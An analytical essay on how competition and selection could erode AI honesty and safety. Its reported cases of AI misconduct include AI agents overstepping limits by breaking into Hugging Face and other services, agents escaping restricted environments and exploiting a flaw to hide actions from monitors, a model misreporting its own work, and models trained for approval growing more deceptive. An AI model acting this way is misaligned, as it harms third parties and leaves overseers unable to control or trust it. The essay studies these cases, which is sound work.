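The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that such selection usually produces selfish creatures. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents best help them beat their rivals, and to give those agents increasing control. In his view, the winning agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules. Because AI generations can be very short, these traits could spread quickly.

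In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet the conditions for selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Wild animals became selfish through selection without anyone choosing which ones bred. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is much more like dog breeding, since people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw.

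Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could defeat the breeders' intentions. They point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers wanted safety, regulators required it, and crashes were expensive. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and its own engineers don't fully understand it. But farmers bred plants for thousands of years without understanding genes, and although they sometimes got poisonous potatoes by accident, breeding didn't become blind selection.

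The comparison with breeding is a good answer to the claim that competition must give AI an instinct for survival, but it is less reassuring about other harmful traits. Airline passengers pay for safety because they would die in a crash. Someone who buys an AI to write advertisements may gain from false claims that harm other people, and would then have little reason to select for honesty.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so this can't explain how selfishness evolved. For selection to be the cause, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their developers noticing and correcting it. This is a fair reply about gradual evolution, but a single AI could become deceptive in some other way, which they don't claim to rule out.

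Heylighen also expects people to select AI for usefulness, which he thinks makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users. He argues that AI has no drive to dominate because, unlike a living thing, it doesn't have to keep itself alive. He worries more about chatbots that confirm people's delusions, and cites reports of users who developed psychosis or killed themselves after such conversations.

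An AI can please people without serving their interests, so human values could seriously erode even if Heylighen's prediction is right. An AI can also do harm without wanting to survive. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, seem to have been trying to get a good score on a test. His argument is more convincing about evolved ambition in today's systems than about the wider effects of selecting for approval.

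### Training AI to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train AI to compete for approval. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, election campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be truthful.

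For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the writing model on the messages that most of this audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to them. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each task used 1,024 examples for training and a separate 1,024 for testing.

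The table shows each trained model's gain against its untrained version. A gain of 6.3 points means the trained model won 56.3% of their contests, whereas equal models would each win half. The last column is the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation. People checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements, including some about other kinds of harm, and agreed with 88.

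| Task and model | Trained on | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | choices | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales, Qwen | choices and comments | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | choices | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama | choices and comments | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | choices | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | choices and comments | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
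| Elections, Llama | choices | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | choices and comments | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | choices | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | choices and comments | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | choices | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Social media, Llama | choices and comments | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in ten of the twelve cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention silicone, and another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist campaign rhetoric rose from 27% to 30% of Qwen's statements and from 23% to about 25% of Llama's. On social media, both models encouraged unsafe behaviour more often, though in fewer than 2% of posts.

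Most messages were still honest. The largest relative increase in deception was 189%, as the share of Qwen's posts that were false rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Deception and success did not always rise together. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3 points raised deception by only 5.7%.

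El and Zou did not also train models on messages chosen at random, so some of the change in deception could be a side effect of the extra training rather than a result of the audience's preferences.

### What a simulated audience can show

A simulated audience lets researchers collect thousands of choices and see what a model learns from them. El and Zou also checked whether the results carried over to people. Human readers preferred pitches from Llama trained on choices and comments over pitches from the untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so the training did make those pitches more persuasive to people. El and Zou did not run this test for elections or social media.

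The simulation can't show how often deception would succeed in a real market. Customers can return a watch case that was sold as silicone but isn't, and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge to penalise made-up claims. American law also prohibits deceptive selling. OpenAI's system rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, but it didn't block their training for sales or social media.

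The results also depended on the description of the audience. When profiles listed only details such as age, sex, education and income, the models again became more persuasive, and product misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest, but its figures are a poor estimate of how much honesty an actual industry would lose.

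If people start using AI assistants to shop for them, an audience made up of AIs will become more realistic. A seller's AI would then learn to persuade other AIs, and how honest it became would depend partly on how well the buyers' assistants checked its claims.

### A market that selects for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a population of 20 AI agents that evolved without any training. All the agents ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same difficult arithmetic problem. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for submitting any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, another copy of Claude created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable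 agents.

One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) that an agent wrote. At the start, agents answered correctly about 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. An average agent therefore lost a little over 200 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds.

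Accuracy rose to 94% in the market where wrong answers were expensive, but fell to 10% in the one where writing was expensive and agents used about half as many tokens. Successful prompts in the second market included phrases like "You are a silent calculator". Claude solves such problems better when it writes out its working, so selection against long answers also selected against correct ones.

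No agent planned this, since Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents, or the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts, about the payments. In a version that removed two agents at random each round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs the change could have been chance. Rewriting alone therefore can't explain the collapse in accuracy.

The collapse was also very fast. Each run where writing was expensive had about 50 replacements, enough to renew the whole population two and a half times. In eight of those ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single original prompt. With large differences in success, selection needed far fewer than 920 generations.

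These agents lost a skill rather than a value, and their underlying model never changed. But values could be lost the same way, since people wanted correct answers and the market didn't reward correctness. Pilgrim and colleagues point to earlier findings that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave much more widely, and that training for human approval encouraged flattery. A company that selects its AI systems for one trait could therefore lose another trait it cares about.

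Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The danger is greater when nobody can easily check an AI's work, as with long-term advice. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, and did not test a market that penalized both errors and token use.

### Does cooperation spread or collapse?

Millidge's hope that competition will produce cooperative minds is easier to test, because researchers can let agents play games and copy the successful ones. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did this over ten generations with a game about giving to others. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. The surviving agents gave advice to newcomers, so some of the change may have come from how the models rewrote strategies rather than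 from selection.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into programs. In populations of 12 agents, those that scored higher left more copies until all the agents shared one attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar used three styles of prompt and ran each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt 500 times under each set of conditions.

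When the attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutrality did in the other two. Aggression won between 2% and 27% of the runs, compared with the third expected by chance. In a harsher test, where eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one move in ten was flipped at random, aggression won between 52% and 77% of the runs.

Aggression started with two-thirds of the population, so it would have won 67% of the time by chance. In nine of the twelve combinations, it won less often than that. Selection still worked slightly against aggression in most cases, but too weakly to overcome its early majority.

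Aggressive strategies also did better when models could criticise and rewrite their strategies. With an equal start, this raised the share of aggressive wins for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2% to 23%. Cooperative strategies may therefore have won partly because the models were bad at writing aggressive ones, and this advantage could shrink as models become more capable.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users then tended to copy others whose agents earned more. The results were much worse in larger groups, where the population became mostly selfish and total earnings were low.

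One of their games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a fund that doubles the contributions and shares them equally. If everyone contributes, everyone gets two units instead of one. But in a group of four, a contributor gets back only half a unit from her own contribution, and in a group of 64, about 0.03. The players also see only how many others contributed, so they can't punish a particular cheat.

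These findings are compatible. In a two-player game, an agent can reward a cooperative partner and retaliate against a cheat, but in an anonymous crowd it can do neither. Zúñiga Bolívar does not settle whether population size or the selection method explains the difference. Still, both results fit Millidge's claim that cooperation needs memory and some way to hold cheats to account. Better enforcement may also help. In the preliminary study *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents that imitated one another all switched to cooperative strategies when punishment was severe enough.

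None of these experiments shows AI systems developing affection or a sense of fairness. The researchers told the models which attitude to adopt or which game they were playing, and selection changed how common each strategy was. *CoopEval* (2026) looked at the reasons language-model agents gave for cooperating under rules designed to sustain cooperation. For some of those rules, the most common reasons were the agent's own payoff and strategic considerations. Agents that cooperate for such reasons could stop when cooperation no longer benefits them.

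### When breeding would become blind selection

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In The Living Library's summary, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while selection arises from the environment in "ecosystem" scenarios. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could evolve faster than animals because it could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design. An AI might work out what it needs to copy itself and then find the necessary code, according to an article on the news site Stuff.

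Müller and his co-authors want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. Boudry replied that AI is still domesticated and not yet a Darwinian threat. Müller's group answered that the danger is too grave to leave to intuition. Both sides agree that unsupervised AI reproduction would be dangerous, and they differ mainly over how close it is.

The change could be gradual. Suppose a company's staff at first examine every new version of its sales agent before copying it. Later, they let a program copy whichever version earns the most. Eventually, the agents earn their own money and rent computers to run their own copies. People lose control of the agents' reproduction only in this last stage, where Mohseni's model of selection would be most realistic.

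But selection can stop favoring people's values in the middle stage, while the company still owns every agent and could stop them all. Pilgrim and colleagues' market is similar, because people wrote the rules and nobody chose wrong answers. Breeding protects only the traits that breeders check, so a company that checks only profit leaves other traits, such as honesty, unprotected. It could keep more of what it values by testing agents for honesty before copying them, if the tests are hard to cheat and the company is willing to reject profitable agents.

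Boudry and Friederich expect that even independent AIs might avoid blind evolution, because very intelligent systems could plan their own development. A single AI with no rivals might well do so. In a multipolar world, however, each AI could plan carefully and still not control which AIs prospered, and those that took time to check their successors might grow more slowly than those that did not. To escape selection altogether, the AIs would need to agree on limits to competition, just as people would.

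## Do competing developers give up safety?

AI companies already need limits on competition that they can't set alone. Dafoe's account of value erosion began with their temptation to cut corners on safety. Safety is a useful test case because developers say they want it but can gain by neglecting it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

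After that, only the winner's caution matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

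The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so if µ is 10, a weak team can rarely catch a strong one that way. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled and the most reckless one wins, so they all abandon safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/µ. A win is worth *e* × *s* more to it than a rival's win. But with *n* teams it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

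*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and Team B has 1.2. If neither team knows these capabilities, the formula gives both a safety level of 1. Team A then wins by 0.6 to 0.2, with no risk of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to take risks. In this example, each team's equilibrium safety level is half its capability, so A chooses 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but now with a 20% risk of disaster.

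If both capabilities are public, A knows how close B is. B would drop every precaution rather than let A win, and would then score 1.2. A has to match that score, so it cuts its safety level to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises to 60%. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. If the enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, A could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would fall back to 20%.

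The next table uses the model's formulas to average the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ still at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. When µ, which measures how much skill matters, is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

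The model's most important assumption is that the race has one finish and one winner. In practice, companies release new AI systems every few months, and the company in second place still has customers. Coming second is therefore less bad than in the model, but the pressure to hurry continues after each release.

The model also treats safety purely as a handicap. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that developers have to make a system safe in some respects before it is useful. The discussion also included a suggestion to add a government regulator, which the model lacks. Finally, the model assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. A real team that wrongly believed its AI was safe would take even fewer precautions than the model predicts.

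### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable AI. The company pledged to stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it adopted a new version without that pledge.

Anthropic (2026) said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before they finished. Anthropic also complained that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that it might be unable to meet the strictest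 requirements alone. The research organisation RAND says that meeting its security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Competition is more prominent in the policy itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic argues in the policy that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others did not. Less responsible developers might then take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider its decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

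The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards and adds regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that work better and cost about the same. But it no longer commits to protecting against theft by foreign governments, and now only recommends that the whole industry do so.

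The old policy had an escape clause that, by the policy's second version, let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund therefore see the main change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. This resembles the public case in the racing model, where a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is.

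People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said so. A reader on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some observers now considered all such commitments worthless, and he asked why anyone else should make this one if Anthropic couldn't.

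Williams and Freund worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return. They also argued that if the obstacle is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. But they ended up more positive than they began, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. A requirement to pause at a threshold also gives a company a reason to deny crossing it.

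The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a company's promises about the future. It is weaker evidence that competition has made AI less safe so far, because the existing protections stayed in place. Competition also explains only part of the change. No company could have met RAND's strictest standard in 2026, even without competitors, though a company without competitors could have waited until it was possible.

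### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training. OpenAI acted after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), broke into four other services. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and many other research jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

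OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It did estimate that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Fortune noted that other research and work on customer products continued. On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, OpenAI launched *GPT-6 Astra*, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic, whose test models had also got into outside systems, reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

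OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

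The company also gave up a finished product. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). The model could do harder tasks without help than earlier ones, but it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done.

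OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore got a successor to GPT-6 Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned. That delay could be expensive, because competitors usually overtake the best model quickly. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and it never said how much revenue it lost.

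OpenAI couldn't count on its rivals to wait. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, had both asked the industry to slow down, but Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reported that President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and Meta disagreed. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June, and by November OpenAI was comparing its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Fable 5.2. Bloomberg described the two companies as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers, and OpenAI advertised Astra as better than Fable on professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI launched Astra days before Anthropic was due to list its shares.

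The replacement was also more dangerous in some respects. The Russian-language news site InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) that the new model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of risk in cybersecurity. It was also the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. The delays allowed time for better safeguards but did not keep more capable models off the market for long.

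These pauses show that a leading developer will accept delays of several weeks while its rivals continue. Nobody knows what it would do if a safety problem took a year to solve.

### Why OpenAI may have stopped

Concern for safety may explain the pauses, but a company that cared only about profit might have done much the same. OpenAI's agents were breaking into other people's computers, so it had to repair the environments meant to contain them. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might have sued.

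Reputation also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of the leading developers after such escapes. OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and planned to sell shares to the public the following year, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another scandal. California, New York and the European Union had also begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

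The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for a real sacrifice, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before the public had the model. But the model's faults also made it a worse product. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model". In one OpenAI test using a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A successor that exceeded its instructions and misled users about it would have been hard to sell to customers such as banks.

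Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that there was still a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. Customers want both, so the market rewards some of the restraint that safety requires, though perhaps not enough.

The clearest evidence that a developer gave up profit for safety would be its decision to hold back a profitable system that could harm strangers, when nobody outside the company knew about the danger. Outsiders would rarely learn of such a case, because the developer might never mention it.

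A pause is just as useful when developers have selfish reasons for it. If lawsuits, regulators and customers punish carelessness, competition can favour safety, as it did among airlines. But competition between governments could weaken that punishment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a contest between the United States and China could start a race to the bottom in regulation as well as safety practices. The paper cites the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", though it finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

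### What experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, before most of these events. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states rush to develop and use AI for an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

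The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6%, with a margin of error from 12.0% to 21.6%, if companies and governments took no new measures. With practical and cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 7%. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from concentration of power fell only from 18% to 11%.

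The experts may therefore consider competition easier to control than concentrated power, but Saeri and colleagues caution that their method can't establish this. They described the measures to the experts only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. They also counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and these are very different outcomes.

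The figures summarise opinions about harm and don't measure whether developers are neglecting safety. The experts' reasons tell us more about that. They named race pressure and the advantage of moving first as causes of the most severe risks. They also judged users and the public most vulnerable to harm from AI, and developers and governments most responsible for preventing it. A developer that slows down bears all of the lost business, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

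### From companies to competing AIs

Between February and November 2026, competition helped to weaken a promise about future safeguards, but accidents led developers to spend more on existing safeguards. These events are some evidence for Dafoe's claim that people sacrifice a value when it puts them at a disadvantage, but they don't show a steady decline in safety. They also aren't selection in Hanson's sense, because no careful company went out of business and left the market to careless ones.

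Safety is unusual among values because neglecting it can quickly hurt the company responsible. OpenAI's agents broke into other firms' systems within days, and the victims could complain. If AI gradually left people with less leisure or less concern for the weak, no incident would draw attention to the loss, and no company would need to stop training. Safety may therefore survive competition better than most of the other things people fear losing. But safety also slows development more directly than many other values do, which gives companies a stronger reason to cut it.

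The racing model helps explain why competition among AIs could be much harsher than competition among companies. Teams in the model take some precautions because a disaster is as bad for them as for everyone else. Suppose instead that the teams are AIs, and that the disaster would kill people but leave the machines unharmed. An AI that doesn't care about people would then gain nothing from protecting them. If there is any enmity between such teams, each does best by setting its safety level to 0, and disaster becomes certain in every row of the table.

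Such AIs could still be careful engineers. They would have good reason to prevent accidents that damaged their own hardware and to avoid building successors with different aims. They would protect people as well only if they cared about them, needed them or feared punishment for harming them.

The pauses of 2026 also depended on human staff who could stop the work. Under OpenAI's new rules, a serious alarm alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. But OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Pausing a dangerous system could then depend on one AI reporting another. In Mohseni's model, that protection fails once too many of the monitors are themselves misaligned.

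## Ways to stop or contain the competition, and their costs

A leading company can pause for a few weeks, but it can't end a race that its rivals want to continue. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future. A world government could ban practices that hardly anyone wants but that help people compete. With strong coordination, many independent powers could agree on such limits and enforce them together. If defending a territory took far fewer resources than conquering it, each community could live as it liked and ignore its rivals.

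### The chance that nothing stops it

If all three conditions fail, Assadi reasons, nobody can prevent an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. The chance of such a future is therefore at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the other two),

where the bar means "given".

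Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. If the chances were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their product would be 0.12. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 40 would have a world government. Strong coordination would arise in 30 of the other 60. Defence would protect communities in 18 of the remaining 30, and competition would decide the last 12.

The later figures have to be conditional because one cause can make several conditions fail. Countries that distrust each other too much to form a world government will probably find treaties difficult too. Suppose that in 35 of the 40 futures with a world government, countries could also have coordinated without one. Coordination would then fail in 35 of all 100 futures, but in 30 of the 60 without a world government, where it was needed. Multiplying 0.6 by the overall figure of 0.35 instead of the conditional figure of 0.5, and then by 0.4, would give about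 8% instead of 12%.

The result is a minimum because a world government might allow competition to continue, or might break up after a million years and leave its successors to compete. If either happened in ten of the 40 futures with a world government, and nothing else stopped the competition, the chance would rise to 22%. Extinction or an AI takeover could also come first, so Assadi multiplies the result by the chance that neither does. If that chance were 80%, the original 12% would fall to 9.6%.

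Dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs. If the three chances of failure were equal, each would have to be below about 21% to bring their product under 1%. An evolutionary future can be good, so the 12% figure isn't the chance of a disaster. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption also challenges Assadi's premise. If agents with good values can match any rival's strategy and keep their share of influence, people might get much of what they want even if all three conditions fail.

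### A single authority

Bostrom wanted a singleton because it could restrain competition without falling behind anyone. Such an authority could form peacefully, but today's international bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but it can't use force.

One country could also conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. A joint AI project among the leading powers would be a partial singleton. It would end the race between its members, but it would also have to stop outsiders to end all competition.

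Advanced AI could make such an authority last. When human rulers die, their successors often want something else, but AI systems don't age, and people could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replaces its workforce with fresh copies.

The same methods could preserve a tyranny. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state would have no rival to keep up with and no freer neighbor where its rulers could see a better way of life. It could stay in power by avoiding all change, even if its economy stagnated. Hanson also worries about decay, because organisms, firms, software and legal systems all seem to rot with age, and a world government would have no competitor to replace it when it rotted.

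Carlsmith compares the rulers of such a world to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. To keep dangerous competitors from gaining power, an authority might limit reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. He warns that people who want more control tend to imagine their favorite version of it, which may not be the one they get. Even without a tyrant, the authority could act like a guild that suppresses newcomers and ends experiment and discovery.

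He also doubts that anyone could carry it out. Rulers would have to foresee conflicts inside their own system, and selection would still act on its departments, companies and ideas. An official who starts to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one who doesn't, even in a world with one government. Freezing everyone's values would prevent this, but people could then no longer learn that some of their values were wrong.

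When a listener suggested banning only locust-like agents, Carlsmith agreed that the problem becomes easier if only a narrow range of values is dangerous. A short list of forbidden aims would require much less control than a plan for the whole future. But people would first have to check the other ways good values might lose, such as a rival's willingness to lie or skip moral reflection.

The decision depends as much on how bad competition would be as on the danger of tyranny. Suppose a well-run singleton is worth 90 out of 100, and unrestrained competition is worth 20. If a badly run singleton is worth nothing, people should prefer a singleton when its chance of being well run is above 22%. If a bad one is worth −50, because it causes great suffering, the threshold rises to 50%. For someone who agrees with the −50 but thinks competition is worth 60, the threshold is 79%.

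Honest mistakes could be very damaging too. When one country adopts a bad policy, its neighbours can see the results and avoid it, but a world government may apply the policy to everyone at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think the design of any global constitution would be enormously important. They also recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no small group can seize power. That would reduce the danger of tyranny but leave more rivals who have to reach agreements with one another.

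### Why rivals fail to agree

Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler to force them. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. Countries have likewise limited their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

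Assadi draws on Fearon's explanation of why rational states still go to war. Suppose countries A and B dispute resources worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If A has a 60% chance of winning everything, it can expect 50 from a war, and B can expect 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both.

They may miss this bargain because of private information. If A has a secret weapon, it may put its chance of winning at 80% and demand at least 70. B doesn't know about the weapon, thinks its own chance is 60%, and demands at least 50. The two demands add up to 120, so no division satisfies both. A could describe the weapon, but then B might find a way to defeat it.

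Even with no secrets, they face a commitment problem, meaning neither can bind itself to keep its word. Suppose they agree to give A 60 and B 40, and the extra resources raise A's chance of winning a later war to 75%. A would now expect 65 from fighting and B only 15, so A could demand up to 85 in return for not fighting. If B expects to end up with less than 30, it does better to fight at once.

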